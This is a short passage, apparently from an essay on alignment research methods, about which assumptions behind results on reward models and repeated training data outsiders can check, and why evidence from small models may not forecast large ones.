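Other assumptions are easier to check. A company could disclose how many times it trained its model on each text without revealing the model or the text, which would help outsiders judge whether a theorem about repeated data applies. Anyone who has a set of answers, with the reward model's score and the gold score for each, can estimate the correlation between the reward model's errors and the gold reward without access to any weights.

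Researchers can also measure the same quantity in open models of several sizes and see whether it changes. A steady trend across many sizes is better evidence than a result at one size, though the trend could still change beyond the largest model tested. The forum post *the pea the mouse and the llm* accepts the objection that some mechanisms appear only at scale, but defends small networks as tools for developing methods. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't justify a forecast about large ones.

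Researchers with full access to a model still couldn't check some assumptions, because even the company that trained it doesn't know the gold reward for work that people can't judge.
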